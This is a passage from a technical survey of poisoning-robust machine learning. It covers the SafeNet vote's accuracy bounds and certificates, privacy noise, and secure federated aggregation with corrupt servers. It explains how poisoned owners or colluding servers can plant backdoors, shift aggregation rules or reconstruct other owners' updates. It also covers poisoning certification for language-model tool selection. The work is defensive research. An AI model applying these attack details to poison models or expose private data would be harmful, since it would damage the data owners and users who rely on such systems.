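The first row shows a vote in which no model can recognize more than two digits, roughly the situation in which SafeNet fails. Mixed groups solve that problem but make each vote easier to corrupt. Ten malicious clients, a tenth of the total, control half the votes if each is in a different group. In SafeNet, controlling half the votes would take half of all owners.

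CARVY-FL also relies on an honest server that sees each client's model update, and a malicious client can fake its update to influence how the server sorts it. Adding mixed groups to SafeNet would require training each group's model on shares, which would take up much of the time SafeNet saves.

Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (*Robust Federated Inference*, 2025) keep separate local models but replace the vote with a small neural network. Each client reports a probability for each class, and the network is trained on simulated attacks to combine these reports. It transforms each report, discards the most extreme of the resulting values, averages the rest and picks a class. Four of the 17 clients could send arbitrary reports. Under the worst of six attacks, the method was 48.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 27.8% for the best of the simpler rules, such as a median of the reports.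 On news articles, the figures were 77.5% and 55.3%.

These gains suggest that a plain vote wastes information, since a model that is 51% sure counts as much as one that is 99% sure. But Dhasade and colleagues compared their network with ways of averaging probabilities, not with a majority vote, so it's unclear how much SafeNet would gain. Their method also needs a trusted server that sees every report and has its own labelled data to train the network. SafeNet's servers, working on secret shares, would have to train it on validation records that poisoned owners helped to supply, and discarding extreme values would require many slow comparisons for every query.

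## What does the robustness guarantee promise, and under which conditions?

Chaudhari and colleagues prove two results about SafeNet's vote. The first is a lower bound on how often the vote is right when up to t owners are poisoned. The second is a certificate for a single prediction, which gives a number of owners that could be poisoned without changing that prediction. The accuracy bound is an average over many patients, so a hospital that fears an attack on one particular patient needs the certificate.

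### How often is the vote right?

Suppose every clean model is wrong on a new sample with probability at most p. The proof assumes the worst about the t poisoned models, namely that they all pass the accuracy test and always vote for the wrong class. If X is the number of clean models that are wrong on a sample, the vote can fail only when

t + X ≥ m/2.

There are m − t clean models, so X is at most (m − t)p on average. The vote has a reasonable chance if this average is below m/2 − t. Solving (m − t)p < m/2 − t for t gives the limit in the theorem:

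t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

With perfect models, the vote would tolerate any share of corrupt owners below half. The limit falls to 37.5% when p = 0.2 and to about 17% when p = 0.4.

X varies from sample to sample, so the proof also has to show that it rarely rises far above its average. If the clean models' errors are independent, X behaves like the number of heads in m − t tosses of a biased coin. A Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for such counts, then gives

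Pr[vote is right] ≥ 1 − exp(−δ²μ / (2 + δ)),

where μ = (m − t)p is the expected number of wrong clean models and δ = (m − 2t)/(2μ) − 1 is the fraction by which that number can rise before the vote may fail.

If four of twenty hospitals are poisoned and p = 0.2, an average of 3.2 of the 16 clean models are wrong. The vote can fail if six or more are wrong, so δ is 0.875 and the Chernoff bound puts the probability that fewer than six are wrong at no less than about 0.57. This is far too cautious, since the exact probability is about 0.92. Chernoff bounds are convenient in proofs but loose for small numbers, and with twenty hospitals the exact figure is easy to compute in a spreadsheet.

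| Poisoned owners out of 20 (p = 0.2) | Chernoff bound | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The limit formula allows seven poisoned owners here, but with seven the vote may be wrong half the time. With six, the vote may be less accurate than a single clean model, which is right on 80% of samples. A hospital that expects six poisoned partners should therefore use its own model, even though the theorem still applies.

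The calculation counts a sample as lost whenever half the models are wrong. This is correct for two classes but pessimistic for ten, where the mistakes of honest models tend to scatter over several wrong classes and the right class can win with well under half the votes.

It is also optimistic because p is an average over ordinary samples. A model that is wrong on 20% of all scans might be wrong on 90% of the scans that show one rare condition, and an attacker who can choose a target would choose one of those scans.

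### Do honest models fail independently?

Independence matters more as the number of owners grows. With 100 owners, 20 of them poisoned, and p = 0.2 again, the Chernoff lower bound on the vote's accuracy is about 0.986 if the clean models fail independently. If they all fail on the same fifth of the inputs, the vote is wrong on that fifth and right on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.8, the same as a single clean model's.

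An even worse case is possible. The vote fails whenever at least 30 of the 80 clean models are wrong along with the 20 poisoned ones. If exactly 30 clean models are wrong on each of 53% of the inputs, and none are wrong on the rest, the vote fails on more than half of all inputs even though each clean model can still have an error rate of 20%. This is the worst possible arrangement, because the clean models make 16 errors per input on average and each failure takes at least 30, so the vote can fail on at most 16/30, or 53%, of inputs. Without the independence assumption, the guarantee therefore drops from 98.6% to about 47%. It is also about 47% for 20 owners with four poisoned, so having more owners doesn't help unless their errors differ.

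Real models share many of their errors, because some inputs are hard for every model and, in these experiments, all the owners train the same kind of model. Chaudhari and colleagues report the accuracy of the owners' individual models and of their vote, which allows a rough test of this. On the census records, the individual models were 77.3% accurate and the vote among 20 of them was 81.4% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 99% of the time. On the ten digits, voting raised accuracy from 80.1% to 89.5%, while independent errors would have given more than 99%.

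The assumption is therefore wrong by a wide margin on both datasets, so the theorem's figure is not a reliable forecast. The worst-case tests in the previous section are better evidence because their results reflect the actual correlations among the honest models.

### Enough validation records

The accuracy bound also requires the clean models to pass the accuracy test. In Chaudhari and colleagues' worked example, two of ten owners are poisoned and the threshold is 30%, so a clean model must get 30 of every 100 validation records right. Even if it gets all 20 of the poisoned owners' records wrong, it can still pass with up to 50 errors on the other 80, an error rate of 62.5%.

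For the vote itself, p must be below 37.5%, which is much stricter. The vote's condition is the stricter one whenever the threshold is below 50%, so a low threshold does not reduce the number of poisoned owners that the theorem allows.

A clean model might still fail through bad luck if there are few records. To keep the chance of this at 1%, the paper's formula requires more than 92 records in this example, or about ten per owner. The argument has a small slip, because the proof bounds the chance that one given clean model fails, but the conclusion covers all eight. The chance that at least one of them fails could be as high as 8%. Bringing that down to 1% takes 134 records, or 14 per owner, which is only about four more per owner.

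The accuracy bound can be too low to be useful even when these conditions are met. When p is just under 37.5%, the bound is close to zero. The owners' clothing models were 71.7% accurate on average, which gives a bound of only about 10% with two poisoned owners. The vote was evidently much more robust in the experiment than the theorem can show. Every clean model passed the test, and a backdoor attack did no better even after three owners were poisoned.

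### Certified predictions

The certificate needs neither p nor independent errors. Suppose 14 of 20 models vote "malignant" and six vote "benign". Each poisoned owner can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Three owners could bring the count to 11 against 9, and a fourth could force a tie, so the prediction comes with a certificate of three. In general, if the top two classes have c₁ and c₂ votes, the certificate is

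⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The certificate is useful even if some of the 20 models are already poisoned. If at most three are, replacing them with honest models would change at most three votes and the answer would still be "malignant", so the client can conclude that poisoning did not change the answer. The answer may still be wrong, since 14 honest models can give the same wrong diagnosis. A certificate of zero is not a sign of an attack, because honest models are often almost evenly split on hard cases.

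Each certificate covers one input. If an attacker adds a backdoor trigger to a scan, the original scan's certificate doesn't cover the altered scan. The models vote on the altered scan separately, and that vote has its own certificate.

SafeNet's prediction protocol returns only the winning class. To issue certificates, the servers would also have to compute the runner-up on secret shares and reveal the size of the winner's lead. This would require extra comparisons and reveal more to the client about how the hospitals' models voted.

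### A gap between the certificate and the protocol

The algorithm for certified predictions adds up the votes of all m models, but the prediction protocol includes only models that passed the accuracy test. This difference matters because a poisoned owner's validation records can influence whether other owners' models pass.

One poisoned owner can overturn a prediction with a certificate of three. Suppose there are many classes and the owners have set a high threshold of 60%. The winning class leads by 14 votes to 6, and nine of the 14 models that vote for it score 62%. One poisoned owner among the twenty gives its validation records absurd labels that no honest model will match. The nine scores fall to 58.9%, those models lose their votes, and the class that was winning loses by 6 votes to 5.

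Chaudhari and colleagues don't discuss this gap, which is an inference from comparing their algorithm with their protocol. The example is invented, so it is not a demonstrated attack on SafeNet. Their threshold of 30% was far below the accuracy of most of the models they tested, but the theorem about certificates should require a low threshold and doesn't.

There are at least two ways to repair it. The owners could drop the accuracy test and accept that a few useless models will vote. Or the servers could account for the test when they calculate the certificate. If all owners supply equally many validation records, t poisoned owners out of m can shift another model's score by at most t/m, which is 15 percentage points for three owners out of twenty. The attacker can't change whether a model passes the test if its score is further than this from the threshold. For the other models, the servers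 would have to assume that the attacker can include or exclude their votes.

### Certificates for language models and for joint models

Before SafeNet, researchers had used the same vote-counting rule for a single organisation that splits its own training data among many models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the rule to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The models vote on each token, and a change to one token can affect all the later ones.

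Many changes to a text model's output are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many training examples an attacker must alter to produce a particular harmful continuation. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word of some cleaning advice, with nine votes for "water", seven for "soap" and four for "ammonia". Changing one model could produce a tie between water and soap, so the ordinary certificate is zero. The attacker would have to change at least three models to bring ammonia into a tie for the lead.

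In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a small language model, on 100 examples each, to select software tools for an AI agent. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to get a different valid tool call. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 models. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Running all the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy.

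Certificates for longer text were much weaker. With 20 models, the part of a response that provably could not change averaged about six tokens with one altered training example and less than one token with nine. Certificates against a specific harmful text covered more tokens, about eight or nine even with nine altered examples.

These figures are in training examples, while SafeNet's certificates are in owners. If a company splits its data at random, one contributor's examples are spread across many models, so a contributor with 1% of the data could influence nearly all the votes. In SafeNet, each owner's data train only one model. A certificate for three of twenty owners therefore covers 15% of the data if all the datasets are the same size.

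Hospitals whose own datasets are too small for voting need a certificate for a joint model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region containing every set of weights that training could produce, given the changes an attacker may make to the data. If all the models in that region make the same prediction, such poisoning could not have changed it. The method works on an ordinary training run without an ensemble, but the region can be much larger than necessary, which may make the certificate worthless.

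*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the attack, the whole training run and the test as one optimisation problem. Its exact solution gives both the best possible attack and the tightest possible certificate. For a one-layer model trained on 100 two-dimensional points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack for up to five flipped labels. Earlier approximate methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of the paper's experiments.

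One owner in twenty would control five records in a hundred. But a poisoned owner could change far more than labels, and the certificate holds only for one random starting point and one order of the training data. A jointly trained neural network with a useful certificate against even one poisoned hospital still seems a long way off.

### Which guarantees survive corrupt servers?

The accuracy bound and the certificate both describe how the vote behaves when models are poisoned. They apply to the answers a client receives only if the servers compute the vote correctly. In the table, "no" means there is no guarantee, though the outcome may still be good.

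| Corrupt servers | Answers match the true vote | Every query gets an answer | Honest owners' data stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to T, semi-honest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Up to T, malicious, in a protocol for semi-honest servers | No | No | No |
| Up to T, malicious, security with abort | Yes | No | Yes |
| Up to T, malicious, guaranteed output delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than T, semi-honest | Yes | Yes | No |
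| More than T, malicious | No | No | No |

Privacy here does not cover what the answers themselves reveal. Chaudhari and colleagues write out proofs only for the first row. Jagielski and colleagues exploited the situation in the second row during training, and a server in SafeNet could exploit it to add votes to a count.

Security with abort protects each answer that arrives, so certificates remain valid. Average accuracy on the answered queries is less protected, because a malicious server may be able to influence which queries get answers. If the vote is right on 92 of 100 queries and the server blocks 50 of those 92, only 42 of the remaining 50 answers are right, or 84%. The server sees only shares of the queries and answers, so it would need outside knowledge to choose which ones to block, for instance that one clinic sends mostly easy cases. Guaranteed output delivery, which is possible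 with an honest majority of servers, removes this problem.

The answers remain correct even when more than T servers are corrupt, as long as those servers are semi-honest. They can pool their shares and read every honest model, and if the poisoned owners upload last, the attacker can design the poisoned models with full knowledge of the others. This knowledge does not weaken either guarantee, because the accuracy bound already assumes that every poisoned model is always wrong, and the certificate holds however the poisoned models vote.

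If more than T servers are malicious, the guarantee fails entirely. They can return any answer and attach a certificate of nine to it. The client cannot detect this, since the certificate comes from the same servers as the answer.

### Adding noise to the vote

The optional noise on SafeNet's vote counts gives differential privacy, which limits how much any one contribution can change the probability of any output. The probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, so one contribution can make an output at most about 11% more likely when ε = 0.1, and up to about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1.

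In user-level differential privacy, a contribution is everything one owner submits. Replacing an owner's model changes at most two counts by one vote each, so Chaudhari and colleagues add Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to every count. This also hides an owner's totals, which protection for single records does not.

The theorem has the same gap as the certificate. Replacing an owner also replaces its validation records, which may change whether other models pass the accuracy test and so change many more than two votes. The stated amount of noise is enough if the servers drop the test, or if no other model scores so close to the threshold that one owner's records could change whether it passes.

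The noise is tolerable for a single query. With ε = 1, it reverses a 14-to-6 lead about 3% of the time and an 11-to-9 lead about 28% of the time. With ε = 0.1, it reverses even the 14-to-6 lead about 40% of the time.

Every query adds to the privacy loss. By the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so 1,000 queries with ε = 1 each have a total of 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection. To keep the total at 1, each query would need ε = 0.001 and noise with a scale of 2,000, when only 20 models vote. A more careful calculation that accepts a failure probability of one in 100,000 lowers the scale to a little over 300, which is still far larger than the number of votes. SafeNet can therefore offer meaningful user-level privacy for a small number of queries, or to a very large group of owners, but not for a heavily used prediction service run by twenty hospitals.

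The method in *Abstract Gradient Training* might reduce the noise. The usual amount is enough for the worst possible dataset, but many predictions are stable and need less. For example, if the vote is 19 to 1, no single owner can change the winner. Sosnin and colleagues use certificates to measure this stability and add less noise to stable predictions. The amount of noise can itself reveal something about the data, so it has to change gradually from one dataset to the next.

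The certificate the client receives is also only approximate, because the servers can reveal only a noisy version of the lead. Chaudhari and colleagues give a formula for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the reported certificate is t, the true one is larger than t − k with probability Φ(k/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2 and a reported certificate of three, the true value is above one with a probability of about 84%. The real probability may be somewhat lower, because the class that wins a noisy count probably benefited from the noise.

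### Does privacy noise help or hurt robustness?

Some randomness can make learning more robust. For example, a learner might see 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and have to predict one more. The attacker knows the outcome of that extra toss and may alter 1% of the others. If the learner always predicts the more common side, the attacker can nearly always make it wrong. About 95% of the time, the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000, so altering 100 tosses is enough to give either side the majority. A learner that predicts heads at random, with a probability that rises gradually with the share of heads, is much harder to manipulate because altering 1% of the tosses shifts that probability only slightly.

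*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. When no available rule fits the data perfectly, an attacker who alters a small fraction η of the examples can push the error of any deterministic learner on a chosen target close to 100%. A randomized learner can limit the additional error to roughly √(dη), where d measures how flexible the class of rules is, and no learner can do substantially better in general. The paper's randomized learner chooses among rules with a technique from differential privacy. The bound doesn't apply directly to SafeNet, because the attacker in this theorem can choose which examples to alter, while SafeNet's attacker is confined to t owners.

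In federated learning the noise tends to do harm. The server may be curious, so each participant has to add noise to its own updates before sending them. The server then finds it harder to distinguish a manipulated update from an honest but noisy one. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, prove that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. For m owners with r records each, t of them malicious, the error is at least on the order of

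d/(ε²mr²) + (t/m) · 1/(ε²r²) + (t/m) · G²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of model parameters and G measures how much the owners' data differ. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of robustness alone. The middle term is the additional cost of having both.

That additional error is t/d times the error due to privacy. For a digit classifier with d = 7,850 parameters and t = 4 malicious owners, the ratio is about 1/2,000, so the additional error hardly matters. Allouah and colleagues could show this only with an aggregation rule designed for the purpose. For common alternatives such as the median of each parameter, their upper bound on the additional error has an extra factor of d. The proof of the lower bound also needs very strict privacy. With 20 owners and 1,000 records each, ε has to be below about 0.015, and this ε is for the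 privacy of single records, which is weaker than user-level privacy.

The malicious participants in this theorem can send anything, which is more than they could do by poisoning data alone. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that methods designed to withstand arbitrary behaviour are also optimal, in a precise sense, when the attacker can only corrupt the participants' data. Designers who expect only poisoned data therefore have little to gain from a weaker defence.

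The lower bound concerns how well the model fits the honest owners' training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The attacker sees everything the server sees and also controls some participants, so it resembles a combined adversary with a semi-honest server. In the paper's attack, the malicious participants first behave normally and watch the honest updates to find out whether a particular record is in the training data. Then they send harmful updates that depend on the answer.

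A little noise makes this attack worse because the attacker can hide harmful updates among the noisy honest ones. With a lot of noise, the attacker can no longer tell whether the record is there, so the attack fails. In experiments with seven participants, one of them malicious, the gap likewise grew and then shrank as the noise increased. According to Boudou and colleagues, practical privacy settings are usually in the range where noise does harm. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that has learned nothing does equally badly on old and new data.

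In all this work on federated learning, the server sees what each participant sends. Allouah and colleagues cite other results showing that privacy and robustness help each other when the server is not curious and only the released model needs protection. Secret sharing comes close to this, because the servers see only shares and can add noise once, to the totals. With ε = 1, the noise on each of SafeNet's counts has a standard deviation of about 2.8 votes. If each of the twenty owners had to add noise of the same scale to its own vote, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 12.6, and a lead of 14 to 6 would mean very little. The advantage disappears if more than T servers are corrupt, because they can then read every owner's vote without noise.

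## Can model updates be combined robustly when the servers combining them are corrupt?

Hospitals whose datasets are too small gain little from a vote among separately trained models, so they need a joint model. Federated learning produces one without moving the data and without running every training step on shares. In each round, a server sends the current model to the data owners (often called clients). Each owner trains the model a little further on its own data and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's weights. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round. Training often takes a thousand rounds or more.

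Averaging gives a malicious owner a lot of influence. In the earlier example, one hospital's false number distorted the average but barely moved the median. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule, such as the median, that limits the influence of a minority of bad updates.

Updates also reveal a good deal about the training data, and a server can sometimes reconstruct examples from them. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding each update with encryption, random masks or secret shares, so the server learns only the total.

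The two remedies conflict because a server that sees only the total cannot compute the median or tell which owner submitted an extreme update. *SAFEFL* (Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues, 2023) gives this conflict as the main reason why few designs deal with both problems. Several servers can compute a robust rule on shares, but this may be very slow. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a private version of FLAME, one such rule, needed 14,840 seconds (about four hours) of server time for a single round with 32 owners. This version also assumes that the servers follow the protocol.

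### A committee instead of a server

The protocol of Franzese and colleagues has no dedicated servers. Every participant, or peer, trains on its own data, and in each round a randomly chosen committee of peers combines the updates. Their example is a group of banks that want a joint fraud detector but must expect competitors to break the protocol whenever they would benefit. The adversary controls a limited share of the peers. The corrupt peers may deviate from the protocol in any way, both as data owners and as committee members, and may share everything they see with one another.

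The protocol guarantees that the committee's result is exactly what the agreed rule gives for the submitted updates, and that nobody learns more about an honest peer's update than that result reveals. It also guarantees that training produces an accurate model even if some peers submit arbitrary updates. These guarantees hold even when corrupt peers collude and cheat. Unlike the others, the accuracy guarantee comes from whichever robust rule the peers choose.

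To accommodate many rules, Franzese and colleagues divide a round of federated learning into three functions:

- F^C is local training, which turns a peer's data and the current model into an update u.
- F^P is preprocessing, which turns u into a value v, for instance by cutting off very large numbers.
- F^R is aggregation, which combines everybody's v into a change to the joint model.

A trusted server would normally do both preprocessing and aggregation. Here the peers do the preprocessing, because each can work on its own update in the clear, while the committee would have to work on shares.

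After preprocessing, each peer splits v into Shamir shares and sends one to each committee member. It uses verifiable secret sharing, so honest members can recover the right value even if corrupt members alter their shares. The peer also proves that v has the permitted form. The committee then computes F^R with a protocol that withstands malicious members, and every member sends the result to every peer. If the results differ, a peer accepts the one most members sent.

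### Checks that become unnecessary

A malicious peer that does its own preprocessing can skip it. For example, if F^P clips every number to between −1 and 1, the peer could submit 500 instead. The committee could demand a zero-knowledge proof that the peer computed F^P correctly, but such proofs take a lot of computation.

Franzese and colleagues noticed that a much simpler proof is often enough. The peer only has to show that its number lies between −1 and 1. If it submits 0.7, the committee can't tell whether the peer ran the preprocessing step, but this doesn't matter because an honest peer with an update of 0.7 would have submitted the same number, and a robust rule already has to handle arbitrary updates.

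This works whenever F^P is *computationally surjective*, meaning that an efficient algorithm can find, for any permitted v, an update u with F^P(u) = v. Every permitted value is then a possible honest output. The algorithm must be efficient because the simulator in the security proof uses it to find an update to submit to the trusted party. The condition would fail if, for example, the permitted set contained all pairs of numbers but F^P only produced pairs whose second number is the square of the first. No update would produce (2, 5), so the peer would need to prove more.

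The simplest of their three examples is RSA, short for robust stochastic aggregation (and unrelated to the encryption scheme). For each weight, a peer submits one bit showing whether its own value is above or below the joint model's. The committee adds up the bits, so every peer has one vote on which way each weight should move, much as every owner in SafeNet has one vote on each prediction. An honest peer could submit any string of zeros and ones.

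To check that a shared value x is 0 or 1, the committee computes x(1 − x), which is zero only for those two values. It can check 100,000 entries together by multiplying each result by a random number and revealing only the sum. If a peer has submitted a 2, that entry contributes −2 times a random number, so the sum is almost certainly not zero.

The other two rules had to change to fit this scheme. *Centered clipping* shortens every update whose overall length exceeds a limit τ. Franzese and colleagues instead limit each weight's change to between −τ and τ, which the committee can check bit by bit. For the same τ, this allows much longer updates. If each of 100,000 weights changes by τ, the update is about 316 (√100,000) times as long as the original rule permits. The robustness proof for centered clipping doesn't cover the modified version, so its robustness is supported only by experiments,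 in which it did about as well as the original against known attacks.

*FLTrust* compares each update with a reference update computed from a small trusted dataset, and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction. In the peer-to-peer version, every peer needs a copy of that dataset, so an attacker knows exactly which direction gets a high weight.

### How large must the committee be?

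The committee needs an honest majority, and a random draw could go wrong. Franzese and colleagues want the probability of a corrupt majority to be below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If a share q of all peers is corrupt and the committee has c members, that probability is

Pr[X > c/2] = Σ C(c, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᶜ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > c/2,

where X is the number of corrupt members and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of c.

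With 10% of peers corrupt, the committee needs 46 members, the size Franzese and colleagues use for RSA and centered clipping. With 20% corrupt, it needs 108, or 111 if an exact tie also counts as a failure, and with 30% it needs about 280. Every peer sends a share to every member, so going from 10% to 20% more than doubles each peer's upload. FLTrust requires the committee to multiply secrets, so fewer than a third of the members may be corrupt, and the committee has 121 members even with 10% of peers corrupt.

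The formula doesn't contain the total number of peers, which suits large populations but is wasteful for small ones. If four of 20 hospitals are corrupt, any nine include at least five honest ones, so the hospitals don't need a random draw. Likewise, if ten of 100 peers are corrupt, any committee of 21 has an honest majority.

In large populations, security depends on the attacker choosing which peers to corrupt before the committee is drawn. An attacker who can wait for the draw and then break into committee members needs only 24 of the 46, which is 2.4% of a group of 1,000 peers.

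Corrupt peers can also try to bias the committee draw. Each peer first commits to a random string, then all peers reveal their strings, and the combination determines the committee. A corrupt peer can wait until the others have revealed theirs and then refuse to reveal its own. If the protocol left out the missing strings, forty corrupt peers could choose among 2⁴⁰ committees and would have a good chance of finding one they control. The peers can prevent this by secret-sharing their strings beforehand, so that the others can recover a string its owner withholds.

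Members may also disconnect. A committee of 46 has to grow to 60 to tolerate the loss of 10% of its honest members.

A committee large enough to protect honest peers' updates doesn't guarantee a good model. The theoretical analysis of centered clipping allows at most 15% malicious peers. If 20% are corrupt, a committee of 108 still protects the honest peers' updates, but the analysis no longer supports any claim about the model's quality.

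### What malicious security costs

Franzese and colleagues measured about 46 seconds of CPU time per round with RSA, 1,000 peers and a model of 100,000 parameters. At that rate, a thousand rounds would take about 13 hours. These times cover only one committee member's computation during aggregation. Real rounds would take longer because they also include local training and sending data over the network.

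RSA was about 30 times faster per round than centered clipping and six times faster than FLTrust, because it sends one bit per weight instead of 32 or 16. But it needed so many more rounds that the other two reached higher accuracy sooner.

Gehlhar and colleagues measured the overhead of different security levels with dedicated servers. They connected a standard machine learning library to a collection of MPC protocols to run the same aggregation rule under each one. The table covers 50 training rounds of a simple classifier that recognizes human activities, such as walking, from smartphone data.

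| Protocol | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Data exchanged for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers, honest majority, semi-honest | 0.12 hours | 0.27 hours | 16 GB |
| Three servers, honest majority, malicious | 0.33 hours | 0.49 hours | 63 GB |
| Two servers, one may be malicious | 3.56 hours | 8.27 hours | 19,087 GB |
| Three servers, two may be malicious | 4.87 hours | 17.64 hours | 57,191 GB |

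If most servers are honest, protecting FLTrust against malicious ones less than doubles its running time. This weakens the case for assuming that servers follow the protocol, at least for small models on a fast network. Protection that works without an honest majority adds far more overhead, and a two-server system needs this kind of protection to withstand a malicious server.

### Two servers and one dishonest owner

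Many designs have data owners split their updates between two servers, and assume that both servers follow the protocol and don't share information with each other. These designs can be fast, but several are vulnerable when a server works with a dishonest owner.

In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, one server learns the distance between every two updates but not the updates themselves. It uses the distances to run a rule such as Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. The rule gives the same result as it would without privacy protection, and communication with the owners takes less than twice as long. The paper allows servers to collude with malicious owners in one place and assumes in another that they have no incentive to. If they did collude, an owner could submit a guess at another owner's update, and the server would see from the distance how close the guess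 was.

In *DSFL*, Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) found a more serious flaw in LSFL, an earlier system. Each owner adds random noise to its update for the first server and subtracts the same noise for the second. The second server then halves each value it received, subtracts the average of all updates, and sends the differences to the first. Suppose owner A's update is 3 and its noise is 5, so the first server receives 8 and the second receives −2. Owner B's update is 6 and its noise is −4, so the servers receive 2 and 10. The average update is 4.5, so the second server sends −5.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

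If A tells the first server that its other value was −2, that server can compute B's other value as 2 × (0.5 + 5.5) − 2 = 10. The server already has B's value of 2, so it can average 2 and 10 to get B's secret update, 6. With more owners, the same calculation exposes all of their updates.

Herath and colleagues replaced the individual differences with comparisons between groups of three owners. Their abstract presents this as a remedy for collusion between owners and servers, but it seems incomplete. The second server learns the total update of each group, and in the paper's example with ten owners, two groups share two members. Subtracting one group's total from the other's gives the difference between the updates of their third members. If one of those two owners colludes with the server, the server can work out the other's update exactly.

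In *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the owners calculate their own FLTrust weights and prove in zero knowledge that they did so correctly. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates, while the other holds the decryption key. A round with 19,000 parameters took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds for a version that computed the weights under encryption.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the first server could let a colluding owner's false proof pass. The second server is also a risk because it generates the proof system's parameters and could keep a secret that allows proofs to be forged. So if either server colludes with an owner, that owner can inflate its weight and poison the model, even if every honest owner's data stay private.

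Zhang and colleagues reduce the work of calculating distances by compressing the updates first. Both servers multiply their shares by the same random matrix, which needs no communication, and then compare the much shorter results. This approximately preserves distances, so the servers can still spot outliers. But if a server told an owner the matrix in advance, the owner could design a change that compresses to zero, and the filter would not detect it. A separate limit on the size of updates would restrict the damage. Their threat model excludes such collusion.

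### What the designs assume and what they check

*Armadillo* needs only one server. Owners encrypt their updates under keys that can be added together, as the updates can. The server adds the encrypted updates, and a smaller secure aggregation gives it the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the total. Owners prove that they followed each step and that their updates are within a set size. The protocol takes three rounds of messages, regardless of the number of owners. Even if the server colludes with some owners, it does not learn the others' updates.

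ELSA (2023), a two-server system, also limits only the size of updates. Gehlhar and colleagues list it as not handling malicious servers, but it is designed to keep updates private as long as one server is honest. These descriptions can both be right, since a design may protect privacy from a malicious server without protecting the combined result.

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) allows malicious servers that collude with malicious owners, provided that most servers are honest. It guarantees security with abort. Owners secret-share some of their records along with their updates, and the servers test each owner's updated model on records from other, randomly chosen owners. The servers score each update by its average change in accuracy, leaving out the highest and lowest changes, and discard the updates with the worst scores. They also reject unusually large updates.

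| Design | Servers | May servers be malicious? | May they collude with owners? | What it does about bad updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franzese and colleagues | Committee with honest majority | Yes | Yes | Checks the form, then runs a chosen robust rule |
| *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* | Two | No | Contradictory | Runs a rule based on distances |
| ELSA | Two | For privacy only | For privacy only | Limits the size |
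| Gehlhar and colleagues | Two or more | Depends on the MPC protocol | Not specified | Runs a chosen robust rule |
| Herath and colleagues | Two | No | Claimed, but doubtful | Filters by distance between groups |
| Fan and colleagues | Two | No | Not if updates are to be checked reliably | Weights updates by direction |
| Choi and colleagues | Honest majority | Yes, with abort | Yes | Limits the size and tests accuracy |
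| *Armadillo* | One | No | For privacy only | Limits the size |

Only Franzese et al. and Choi et al. clearly cover a single adversary that controls both malicious servers and malicious owners. With a suitable protocol, the system by Gehlhar et al. could probably handle this adversary too, because general-purpose MPC allows whoever operates a corrupt server to choose inputs as well.

Limiting the size of each update may not stop a backdoor, because small changes add up over many rounds. Suppose no owner may change a weight by more than 1 per round, and five of 100 owners plant the corner-pixel backdoor described earlier by always raising that pixel's weight by 1. The honest owners' updates don't change this weight, so it rises by 0.05 per round and reaches 50 after a thousand rounds, even though every update was within the limit.

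### A correctly executed rule can still fail

Even a perfect protocol can only match the result of an honest server running the same aggregation rule, so any attack that defeats the rule on an honest server also works against the protocol.

Even a sensible rule such as the median can break down in large models. If the honest values for a weight follow a normal distribution, attackers who submit a tenth of the updates can shift the median by about 0.14 standard deviations. That shift is harmless for one weight, but attackers can shift a million weights at once, and the combined shift then has a length of 0.14 × √1,000,000 = 140 standard deviations.

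*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) calls rules whose worst-case error grows in this way *weak*. One such rule is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. A recent attack called HiDRA exploits this weakness in practice, causing large losses of accuracy.

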